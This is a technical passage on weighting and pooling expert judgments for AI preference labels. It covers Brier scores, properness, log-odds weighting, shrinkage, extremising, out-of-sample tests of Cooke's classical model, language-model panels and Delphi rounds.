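Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object that these scores can favour a badly calibrated expert. They imagine two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days given a probability below 50% and on 99% of the days given one above 50%. The miscalibrated forecaster gets the lower Brier penalty, 0.09 against 0.17 on the scale used here.

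Nane and Cooke conclude that such scores are generally unfit for evaluating or combining experts. Their argument is strong when someone must use the probabilities exactly as stated, but weaker for preference labels. The miscalibrated forecaster is on the right side of 50% for 99% of days, compared with 75% for the calibrated one. An organiser who noticed this on the seeds could convert forecasts above 50% to 99% and those below to 1%, which would cut the Brier penalty to 0.01. No such correction could supply the knowledge that the calibrated forecaster lacks. Yet the classical model's calibration test would give the miscalibrated forecaster, who is the more useful of the two, a score of practically zero.

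The Brier score has a weakness too, because it can fail to reveal poor calibration. Nane and Cooke point out that someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same score whether 50 or all 100 land heads, although 100 heads would be strong evidence that 50% was wrong. An organiser should therefore check calibration separately, even when using the Brier score to compare experts.

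A Brier score does not determine a weight by itself. One approach is to choose the weights that give the pool its best score on the seeds, but Cooke warns that these weights often have little to do with how well each expert did. Such weights may also tempt experts to skew their answers towards the result they want. A simpler approach is to correct each expert's probabilities for over- or underconfidence, then pool the corrected values. The 95% lawyer's answers become 70%, and the two lawyers then count equally, which seems right given their identical records.

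### Whether the scores encourage honesty

An expert who wants more influence might misstate a belief to improve the score. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define the terms in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an expert believes that A has probability q of being better but states p, the expected penalty is

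q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expert can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q.

A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome would break this property. An expert who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so experts would learn to exaggerate their confidence.

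Researchers dispute whether the classical model's score is proper. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether it gives experts an incentive to report honestly on each variable, and Calleo lists the claim that the calibration score is improper among the model's standing criticisms. Cooke replies that the full score, with its cut-off, is strictly proper asymptotically (as the number of seeds grows). His proof concerns an expert's average probabilities over a whole set of questions that the expert regards as independent.

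Both positions can be right, because an expert can be honest on average without being honest on each question. Suppose an expert knows nothing about ten seeds. On five of them, the expert gives an absurdly low 5% quantile and an absurdly high median, so the true value is certain to fall in the second bin. On the other five, the expert gives an absurdly low median and an absurdly high 95% quantile, so the true value is certain to fall in the third. These answers produce counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, the same as Adams's, and a statistical accuracy of 0.55. An honest expert with perfect calibration would average only about 0.44 on ten seeds, because luck makes the counts uneven.

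The information score does not prevent this trick. By placing the absurdly high median just below the 95% quantile, the expert can pack 45% of the probability into a narrow band and look well informed. Anyone who read the answers would notice, so the trick mainly proves that the formula can reward dishonest answers. A subtler version, such as deliberately shifting one or two ranges so that they miss the true value, would be harder to spot.

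With preference labels, an expert can look calibrated by answering 50% every time. The Brier score doesn't reward this, because an expert with any knowledge of the answer expects a better score from stating what they know.

### Weighting bare choices

Many preference datasets record only which answer each expert chose, not how sure the expert was. Bickel (2010) describes the same problem with multiple-choice exams in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*. If one student gives an option a 51% chance of being right and another gives it 49%, they get opposite marks, although they know almost the same. Even without knowing how sure the experts were, a panel's organiser can use each expert's accuracy on the seeds to decide how much to weight that expert's choices.

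Suppose one expert, who is right 90% of the time, picks A, and two experts who are right 60% of the time pick B. A simple majority chooses B. To weigh the choices by accuracy, start with even odds between A and B. The 90% expert is nine times as likely to pick A when A is better as when B is better, so that choice multiplies the odds for A by 9. Each 60% expert's choice divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5:

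odds for A = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean that A is better with probability 0.8.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. An expert with accuracy q gets the weight ln(q / (1 − q)), called the log-odds. The 90% expert gets a weight of 2.20 and each 60% expert gets 0.41, so at least six 60% experts would have to agree on B to outvote the 90% expert. An expert with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero.

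This calculation is the best possible one only under certain assumptions:

- **Independent errors.** If the two 60% experts always make the same mistakes, their choices count as one, and the probability for A rises from 0.8 to 0.86. Shared errors matter more when experts agree. Three independent experts with 80% accuracy who all choose A make A 98% likely, but if they always agree because they share the same training, A is only 80% likely.
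- **An even prior.** Before anyone votes, A and B must be equally likely to be better. If B came from a model that wins 80% of such comparisons, the starting odds for A would be 1 to 4, and the same three votes would leave A and B level at 50% each.
- **Known accuracies.** The figures of 90% and 60% must be the experts' true accuracies on pairs like this one, rather than estimates from a few seeds.

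The method also presupposes that one answer really is better.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used weights of this kind for panels of AI judges and reward models that compared pairs of answers with known winners. After a further correction for over- or underconfidence, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four test sets. On RewardBench 2, the logarithmic penalty was 0.006 for the full panel of 174 reward models and 0.013 for the best five. A weak judge's dissent can signal that a pair is difficult, so removing weak judges, as the classical model's cut-off does, discards useful information.

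In theory, even a judge who is usually wrong can help. The formula gives a judge with 30% accuracy a negative weight, which reverses the judge's votes and makes them as informative as those of a judge with 70% accuracy. Reversing votes is reasonable for AI judges tested on hundreds of pairs, but risky for a specialist tested on ten. An expert whose true accuracy is 60% has a 5% chance of getting three or fewer of ten seeds right. In a panel of ten such experts, there is a 43% chance that at least one will do so, and the formula would then reverse that expert's votes even though the expert is usually right.

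### Shrinking uncertain accuracies

With few seeds, an unusually good score is partly luck, so the organiser should move each estimated accuracy towards the group's average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the accuracies in the example came from ten seeds, on which the experts scored 9, 6 and 6, an average of 70%. One way to shrink them is to pretend that each expert also answered some extra seeds at the group's average rate. With ten extra seeds, the expert who got 9 right has 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the other two have 13 out of 20, or 65%.

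| Extra seeds added at the group average | Estimated accuracies | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 60%, 60% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80%, 65%, 65% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 77%, 67%, 67% | 0.45 |
| Unlimited (all experts treated alike) | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.30 |

The amount of shrinkage can therefore reverse the answer. To choose it, the organiser can estimate how much of the spread in scores is real:

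share of each difference to keep = (observed variance − variance expected from luck) / observed variance

The variance of the three scores is 0.03. If all three experts were 70% accurate, luck alone would produce a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, or 0.021. That leaves 0.009, so the organiser keeps 0.009 / 0.03, or 30%, of each score's difference from the average. The estimates become 76%, 67% and 67%. A is now better with probability 0.43, so the weighted answer is B, the same as the majority's. If the experts had got the same percentages on 100 seeds each, the organiser would keep 93% of each difference, and A would be better with probability 0.77.

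Three experts give only a very uncertain estimate of the spread, so scores from earlier panels in the same field would help. Accuracies can also be shrunk towards 50% instead of the group average. Li's method does this slightly, by in effect adding one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record. In the example, the accuracies become 83%, 58% and 58%, and A's probability is 0.72. Shrinking towards 50% makes sense for an unfamiliar AI judge, which may be no better than chance. For a panel of qualified specialists, the group average is usually a better target.

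### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

When experts state probabilities, the organiser can pool them in several ways. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves, as the classical model does with distributions. Logarithmic pooling averages their log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. Both can use equal or unequal weights. Adding the log-odds instead of averaging them treats each expert's opinion as separate evidence. For two equally weighted experts and an even prior, the results are:

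| Stated probabilities for A | Average probability | Average log-odds | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| 98% and 50% | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| 98% and 20% | 59% | 78% | 92% |

Logarithmic pooling gives confident experts more influence. This helps when someone is 98% sure for a good reason, such as recognising a fatal drug interaction, while a colleague says 50% because they have never heard of it. But it does harm when the expert is overconfident, and an expert who says 100% overrules everyone who gives a less extreme answer. Linear pooling limits the damage any one person can do, so it is the safer choice for a panel whose calibration nobody has checked.

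Both kinds of average can be too cautious. Suppose a pharmacologist is 80% sure that A is better because B gets a dose wrong, and a rheumatologist is 80% sure because B misses a diagnosis. Neither noticed what the other did. Together they have more evidence than either has alone, so the pooled probability should be above 80%, and 94% if their evidence is fully independent. But if two rheumatologists are both 80% sure because they remember the same guideline, the second opinion adds almost nothing and 80% is about right.

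Pushing a pooled probability away from 50% is called extremising. The organiser multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a:

final log-odds = a × average log-odds

When the factor a is 1, the average doesn't change. When a equals the number of experts, the result is the sum of their log-odds. For two experts at 80%, a factor of 1.5 gives 89%. A factor below 1 pulls the probability towards 50%. For example, a factor of 0.29 turns the overconfident lawyer's 95% into 70%.

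The organiser can use seeds to choose the factor. If the pooled probability is 70% on a set of seeds and the favoured answer is right on 85% of them, the factor should be about 2. Li fitted such a factor, plus a constant that corrects any general lean towards one answer. For preference labels, the organiser can usually set the constant to zero by randomising which answer is called A. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) extends the idea to whole distributions of a quantity, using a single adjustable number, and applies it to economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank.

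Panels that compare AI answers probably need less extremising than panels whose members have separate sources of information, because the experts comparing answers all read the same two texts. Written reasons can help the organiser judge how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Extremising is inappropriate when experts disagree because their values differ. If 70% of psychiatrists prefer a warm answer and 30% prefer one with clearer limits, changing 70% to 85% would only understate the minority.

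## Testing whether performance weights beat equal weights

In the example above, Dr Adams received 81.5% of the weight based on ten seed questions. Testing whether this beats giving each of the three physicians a third would require the answers to the target questions, which are seldom available. Researchers have therefore tested performance weighting on the seed questions. Most of their evidence comes from forecasts of quantities in risk analysis, a little comes from yes-or-no events and from language models, and none comes from preference labels.

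### The dispute over the early tests

In 2008, Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 studies and showed that performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions. Hemming and colleagues added 33 later studies and found performance weights ahead in 76 of the 78. But these in-sample tests overstate the benefit of weighting, because they use the same seed questions to set the weights and measure the result. If ten experts are each right 75% of the time, the luckiest will get about 18 of 20 seed questions right, and a pool that follows that expert will look 90% accurate. On the next 20 questions, the same expert will get about 15 right.

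In 2008, Clemen called for out-of-sample tests, which use questions not used to set the weights. He proposed removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights on the others and scoring the pool on the one left out. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) recounts the results of his test and later ones. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies Clemen tried, and a result at least that good would occur about one time in five if each method were equally likely to win. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40. Some of their scores differ widely from the published ones, and they did not report checking their code against the standard software.

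Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting, and gave an example with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads five times in ten. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's probability as under the second's, which raises the pooled probability of heads to 68%. The analyst then scores the pool on the missing tail, which now has a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed, so the pool does badly on all ten tosses.

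This example depends on the even split. If the coin had landed heads eight times, removing one head would leave the first expert far ahead, and the pool would predict that head well. Averaged over every possible run of ten tosses of a fair coin, the pool gives the removed toss a typical probability of 43%, which is better than 32% but worse than the 50% from equal weights. Removing one seed at a time can therefore exaggerate how much weighting hurts predictions in a particular dataset, but some of the harm is real, because weights based on a few observations partly reflect luck.

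### Splitting the seeds

Later tests set the weights using one group of seeds and scored the pool on the rest. Cooke did this with 13 panels that had at least 16 seeds each, using each half to predict the other, and performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues then tried every possible split in 62 studies, which means 1,022 splits for a study with ten seeds. Performance weights did better in 45 of the studies.

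Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's code to 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. Their main test uses about 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. A study with ten seeds has 45 possible splits into eight and two. For every split, they multiply each pool's statistical accuracy by its information score, as the classical model does for experts. They then divide the average for performance weights by the average for equal weights, so a ratio above 1 means performance weights scored better.

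Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds.

| | In-sample, 33 studies | Out-of-sample, 33 studies | Out-of-sample, 49 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights led | 32 | 26 | 42 |
| Typical ratio (geometric mean) | 3.36 | 1.44 | 1.63 |

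If weighting made no difference, 26 or more wins in 33 would happen about once in a thousand. If the earlier results didn't change, the totals imply that performance weights won in all 16 added studies. However, most of the in-sample advantage disappears when the weights are scored on new seed questions.

The result also depends on how many seed questions set the weights. When Colson and Cooke used 20% to 40% of them, performance weights beat equal weights in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which chance could easily explain. The advantage was statistically significant at every share they tried from 50% up. Cooke devised the method he was testing, but the data are public, so critics can repeat the analysis.

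An organiser cannot assume that a particular panel will follow the average. In the San Diego study, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61 in-sample, against 0.36 for equal weights. Out-of-sample, they did worse than equal weights at every training size, and scored less than half as high when 80% of the seeds were used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke suggest running the split test on each new panel and considering equal weights if performance weights fail it.

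### Narrower ranges and their cost

Performance weights do better in these comparisons because they produce more concentrated estimates. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted pools had about twice the information of the equal-weighted pools but only about 75% of their statistical accuracy. In the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges.

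They conclude that weighting makes estimates much more informative "without sacrificing statistical accuracy", since an expert with perfect probabilities would average 0.5. But the difference between 0.43 and 0.54 may matter more than it appears, because each test uses only two or three seeds. On two independent seeds, a pool whose 90% ranges contained the true value 90% of the time would average about 0.56. If misses were split equally above and below the ranges, an average of 0.54 would correspond to ranges that contain the true value about 88% of the time, and 0.43 to ranges that contain it about 75% of the time. These rough figures suggest that performance weights may produce noticeably overconfident ranges.

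*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which covers 112 overlapping sets of expert judgments, shows the same trade-off between accuracy and information. Performance weights gave much more information than equal weights but tended to have lower statistical accuracy. The least accurate experts typically give the narrowest ranges.

Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights made pooled forecasts more informative without reducing their statistical accuracy, though only in-sample. They had 58 volunteers in eight groups forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at the next survey. The volunteers followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and estimate again before the organiser pools the answers. The median group's statistical accuracy was 0.36 with equal weights and with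 most versions of performance weights. Its information score rose from 1.14 with equal weights to between 1.56 and 1.68 with three of the four versions of performance weights. But for some groups, the weighted pools' best estimates were further from the truth than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights aren't guaranteed to improve forecasts, and that whether an improvement justifies the extra work depends on the decision.

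For preference labels, a narrower range often changes nothing. Suppose the question is again what share of people asking about Accutane are already pregnant. The equally weighted pool has a median of 8% and a 90% range from 2% to 30%, while the weighted pool has the same median and a range from 5% to 13%. Dr Adams prefers Llama's answer if the share is above 4.8%, and Dr Baker prefers it only above 16.7%:

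| | Chance that the share is above 4.8% | Chance that it is above 16.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 74% | 32% |
| Performance weights | More than 95% | Less than 5% |

Adams would choose Llama's answer and Baker would choose GPT-4's with either pool. The narrower range would affect training only if the organiser recorded the probability instead of a single winner. Adams's label would then change from 0.74 to more than 0.95, which would be an improvement only if that much confidence in the narrower range were justified.

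A change in the median is more likely to change a choice, but weighting improves it less. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to produce a single best estimate. The simplest, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. Pooling whole distributions with equal weights cut the error by about 32%, and switching to performance weights cut the remaining error by 12%. The 12% is probably an overestimate, because Cooke and colleagues used the same seeds to set the weights and measure the error.

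One of their examples shows why pooling distributions helps so much. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but both pooled distributions had medians close to 200. A few very high estimates can pull up an average of medians without moving the median of the pooled distribution much.

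Out-of-sample evidence on best estimates is more favourable to weighting. In Eggstaff's analysis, the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal pool's in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the answers from only 62 studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. A closer median also doesn't always change the label. If the threshold is 4.8% and the truth is 9%, a median of 8% is closer than one of 12%, but both lead to the same label.

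### Whether the differences between experts last

Seed scores are useful for weighting only if an expert who does well on the seeds is likely to do well on the targets. Cooke and colleagues tested part of this by randomly shuffling the experts' answers to each seed within a panel, 1,000 times per panel. An imaginary expert might receive Adams's answer to the first seed and Chen's to the second. If experts' scores differed only because of luck or a passing distraction, scores in the shuffled panels should be as widely spread as in the real ones.

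Experts' statistical accuracy varied more in the real panel than in the typical shuffled panel in 40 of the 49 studies, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The figure of 40 is inferred from the reported p-value. Cooke and colleagues estimate that differences between experts may be due to chance in about a fifth of panels.

The shuffling test shows that experts were consistent across one set of seeds, but something other than knowledge of the field could explain this. Some experts may habitually give ranges that are too narrow, which would lower their statistical accuracy on every seed but would not affect their choice between two answers. Related seeds could also explain the consistency, because shuffling would spread one expert's run of related misses over the whole panel.

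Williams and colleagues describe a difference between experts that had little to do with medical knowledge. Before a clinical trial, three neurology specialists answered ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. Expert 1's answers to the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people were far from the other two experts' answers, and the classical model gave Expert 1 no weight. Without those four questions, Expert 1 would have received 45% of the weight, the largest share. The target questions asked for probabilities, so Expert 1 may have been the best guide to them.

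When Williams and colleagues removed one seed at a time, the squared error of the median was 14.7 with performance weights and 26.6 with equal weights. The two methods performed about equally on two measures that score the whole distribution. The test used only three experts and ten seeds, so it is weak evidence either way.

The quality of the best expert was the most useful predictor of a gain. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. The number of experts and seeds mattered less. An organiser can check the best expert's score before deciding whether to use performance weights, although that score is uncertain when there are few seeds.

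Even when the method works on average, the weights in one panel can be unstable. Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds. Across the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of the eight, the share ranged from zero to all of the weight, depending on which three seeds were left out. The split tests therefore support the weighting method in general but not any one panel's particular weights.

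### Yes-or-no events

A yes-or-no event is more like a preference label than a quantity is, because the event and the label each have two possible outcomes. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used forecasts from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Participants ranged from self-taught amateurs to intelligence analysts and worked in groups of about ten. They estimated the probability of events such as Turkey releasing an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date.

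The researchers had enough data to calculate performance weights for only one group in one year, 2013–14. The weights improved that group's average Brier score slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant, and the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the result. Weighting also had little chance to help, because the organisers had filled this group with the previous year's best performers, who probably differed less from one another than the members of an ordinary panel do.

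Choosing those members was itself a form of weighting, and it could be tested on later questions. In each year with a selected group, that group did better than the others, though again not significantly. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, selected far more strictly. Colson and Cooke point out that it in effect gave no weight to 98% of its participants. A developer who can find only ten qualified specialists cannot be that selective.

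Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, add that the evidence for performance weights comes from experts' estimates of quantities rather than of the probabilities of events. Organisers who ask for probabilities often omit seed questions, because they would need many more of them to score probabilities reliably.

The tournament results are also a reason not to use confidence in place of seed scores. Participants gave a range around each probability. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found no reliable link between narrower ranges and better Brier scores among participants who answered at least 20 questions.

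### Language models weighted by seed scores

Using many seeds is much easier with language models than with human experts, because models can answer thousands of questions. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. The models stated a probability for each option. In each subject, a fifth of the questions served as seeds and the rest as targets.

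Zheng and Zhang call their method "Cooke weighting", but it is not the classical model. It has no statistical accuracy score, information score or cut-off. A model's weight depends on its average logarithmic penalty on the seeds:

weight ∝ exp(−average penalty)

This gives much more even weights than Cooke's classical model. The best and worst models had average penalties of 0.60 and 1.76 on the targets. If their penalties on the seeds were the same, the best would get about three times the weight of the worst. Cooke's model gave Adams about 300 times Chen's weight when their information scores were equal.

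| Method | Correct answers | Average logarithmic penalty | Wrong with more than 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 83.81% | 0.636 | 1.76% |
| Majority vote | 84.22% | 0.645 | 4.97% |
| Weights from the share of seeds right, by subject | 85.30% | 0.613 | 1.82% |
| Weights from the penalty over all subjects | 86.99% | 0.583 | 1.79% |
| Weights from the penalty in each subject | 87.78% | 0.558 | 1.82% |
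| Best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.97% | 0.601 | 3.29% |

The weights recovered nearly everything that equal averaging had lost by including weak models, but they did not beat the best model's accuracy. However, the weighted pool gave better probabilities than that model and made fewer confident mistakes. An organiser who needs only a winner could therefore use the seeds to find the best model and drop the rest, while one who wants to record probabilities has a reason to keep the panel.

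With only three leading models, weighting raised accuracy from 86.02% to 88.03%, slightly above the best single model's 87.77%. GPT-5.4 answered only about 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and 88% for Claude, although Zheng and Zhang call this panel homogeneous. On MMLU, an easier benchmark where the three models' scores were closer together, weighting scored 94.04%, equal averaging 93.86% and a simple majority 94.19%.

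Subject-specific weights need more seeds than a single overall weight per model. In the seven-model panel, subject-specific weights gave 85.85% accuracy with five seeds per subject, below the 86.52% from overall weights. With 50 seeds per subject, they did better than overall weights, at 87.42% against 86.78%. A medical panel would have the same problem if its organiser wanted separate weights for cardiology and dermatology, because each field would have only a few seeds.

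The largest gains came from panels that included experts designed to give wrong answers on some subjects. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to three real models, and some of the artificial experts were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics questions was then 67.41% with equal averaging and 88.89% with subject-specific weights. An organiser who buys labels from an unfamiliar supplier may need subject-specific weights for protection, but a panel of vetted specialists is less likely to include someone so consistently wrong.

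The models were answering questions with fixed answers, not judging which of two outputs was better. The results show that seed scores can identify better sources on similar questions when seeds are plentiful, but not whether performance weights would help with ten specialists and 20 seeds each.

### When weights would change a preference label

For bare choices, the possible gain can be calculated if the experts' accuracies are known. Suppose five experts compare two answers, one of which really is better, and their errors are independent. The best possible weights are the log-odds of each expert's accuracy:

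| Experts' accuracies | Simple majority | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 80%, 75%, 75%, 75%, 70% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 85%, 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| 95%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 90.3% | 95.4% |

In the second panel, weights make no difference. The experts' accuracies differ, but any three experts outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote always matches the majority. In the third panel, the weighted and equal-weight votes disagree only when the best two experts oppose the other three, which happens on about 3% of pairs. The gain from weighting is large only when one expert is far better than the rest.

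Mistaking an ordinary expert for an outstanding one lowers accuracy more than overlooking an outstanding one. If all five experts are 75% accurate but the organiser gives one of them the weight of the 95% expert in the last row, the panel's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 82.6%. Following that person alone would lower it to 75%. The classical model's optimised cut-off often concentrates weight like this, leaving one or two experts with all of it. When experts estimate quantities, this can narrow the pooled range, but when they choose between options, it discards the votes that would have corrected the chosen expert's mistakes.

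By these figures, the heavier weight raises accuracy by 5 percentage points if the expert is outstanding and lowers it by 7 if not, so it improves accuracy on average only if the organiser is at least 58% sure that the expert is outstanding. Twenty seed questions can help settle this, because an expert who is right 95% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least 19 right, while one who is right 75% of the time has only a 2% chance. But with five ordinary experts, there is a 12% chance that at least one will reach 19 by luck.

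It is unknown how often panels of specialists resemble the last row. The HealthBench analysis measured how lenient physicians were, not how often they were right. An organiser could test weighting directly by using some comparisons with known answers to set the performance weights, then applying both those weights and equal weights to the rest. Only pairs on which the two rules disagree would help show which is more accurate. An 80% chance of detecting the benefit would require about 250 test pairs for the panel with one outstanding expert and about 3,700 for the panel whose accuracies range from 65% to 85%.

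## Running Delphi rounds and expert discussions

Weighting changes how much each expert's vote counts, but it doesn't help experts notice what they missed. Suppose one of two treatment plans contains a wrong dose, and each of five physicians has a one-in-three chance of noticing it. If those who miss it choose at random, a simple majority will pick the safer plan 79% of the time. There is an 87% chance that at least one physician notices the dose. If that physician can point it out and the others can check it, the panel will be right 93% of the time.

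Discussion can spread mistakes in the same way, especially when they come from the most senior person in the room. Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol are meant to let experts share facts while still making their own judgments. The evidence on whether they do so comes from general-knowledge questions, risk estimates, rankings of computer code and panels of language models, and none of it comes from preference labels.

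### The Delphi procedure

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe an early trial at RAND in which experts answered a series of questionnaires and received feedback on the group's opinions between rounds. The experts estimated bomb requirements, and a chart on the website Sustainability Methods shows their answers converging from round to round. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explains a version with four questionnaires, in which experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group must defend or reconsider them.

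Applied to a preference label, the procedure looks like this:

1. Each expert reads the request and both answers alone, states a probability that answer A is better, and writes a short reason.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary without names. It gives the median, the spread and the reasons on each side.
3. Each expert privately gives a new probability, which may be the same as the old one.
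4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, then pools the last answers.

A Delphi process can end when the experts agree, when their answers stop changing, or after a set number of rounds. According to *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), two or three rounds are usually enough for consensus. But consensus is a poor stopping rule for preference labels because, unlike the other two, it rewards experts for agreeing. Busy experts will soon realise that the work ends when the dissenters give in.

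Anonymity is harder to keep in a small field, where specialists who have read one another's papers for years may recognise a colleague from two sentences. The facilitator can paraphrase the panellists' reasons to hide who wrote them, but Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, warn that the facilitator's framing then affects what the panel sees. They also cite Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their participants before the end. If the people who drop out are the ones who disagree, the remaining panellists will appear to agree more than the full panel did.

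### Adding a discussion

In the IDEA protocol, experts see one another's first estimates and then discuss them openly, in a meeting or by email. Each expert then gives a final estimate in private, and the organiser pools these, typically with equal weights. Hemming and colleagues note that most of the benefit of pooling comes from the first 5 to 12 participants. The experts can question one another during the discussion, which a written summary does not allow, but they lose the protection of anonymity while they talk. Giving the final estimate in private restores some of that protection, since nobody has to concede a point or defend a position in front of colleagues.

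The three imaginary physicians who compared the Accutane answers show what either method can and cannot change. Adams and Chen would accept upsetting 20 people with Llama's warning to reach one who is pregnant, but Baker would accept only 5. From their estimates of how many senders are pregnant, each physician's first probability that Llama's answer is better follows directly. The later ones are invented:

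| Physician | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Baker | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Chen | 5% | 65% | 70% |
| Average | 43% | 58% | 60% |

The first summary gives a median of 30%, a range of 5% to 95%, and three reasons. Adams wrote that some patients say "if" when they have already tested positive and are afraid of the answer. Chen wrote that patients on this drug take regular pregnancy tests, so few will be pregnant without knowing it. Baker wrote that a message about abortion may frighten people out of asking again.

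Chen had never considered that a patient might ask a hypothetical question to hide a positive test, and now raises the estimated share of pregnant senders from 2% to about 6%. Adams had forgotten about the regular tests and becomes a little less sure. Baker's estimate of the share also falls slightly, but it was never Baker's main reason for preferring GPT-4's answer. Hardly anything changes in the second round, so the organiser stops.

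The average has crossed 50%, so the label would change from GPT-4's answer to Llama's. Most of the change came from one physician learning one fact. The gap between Adams and Baker has shrunk only from 65 points to 60, and a third round would probably not close it, because their disagreement was never about the facts.

### Agreement without accuracy

Experts who see a group average tend to move towards it, and this alone makes a panel look better than it is. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 2, 10 and 18, and the true value is 14. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the estimates become 6, 10 and 14. The spread halves, and the experts' average error falls from 6.7 to 4. But the pooled estimate is still 10, which the organiser could have got by averaging the first answers.

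The pooled estimate improves only if the experts closer to the truth change their estimates less than the others do. If the expert who said 18 had kept that estimate while the expert who said 2 moved to 6, the average would have risen to 11.3.

In 1968, RAND compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion, using questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Dalkey (1969) reports in *The Delphi Method* that 14 groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. How far people moved their answers depended on their distance from both the group's median and the truth. This suggests that people further from the truth moved more, which would explain why the estimates became more accurate as well as closer together.

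However, the participants were students recalling general knowledge, and "more often than not" allows for many failures. Dalkey also limited the experiments to factual questions. The experiments give some reason to expect rounds to help Chen, but no reason to expect them to improve the answer about Baker's trade-off.

Later research on people has had mixed results. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites some studies in which social influence led to herding and lower accuracy, and others in which it helped. In several of the favourable studies, small groups each agreed on an estimate, and the average of those estimates was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's independent estimates. Using separate groups keeps some independence, because a mistake that spreads through one group does not reach the others. An organiser with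 only ten specialists could still run two groups of five.

The researchers' own experiment used three small language models from different companies. The models estimated how many disks were in a jar, exchanged short messages until they agreed, and then each gave a new estimate. Individual estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 3.0 before the conversation and 2.5 after it. Averaging the three first estimates would have reduced the factor to 2.8, so averaging accounts for about half of the improvement in squared error and the conversation for the rest. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking.

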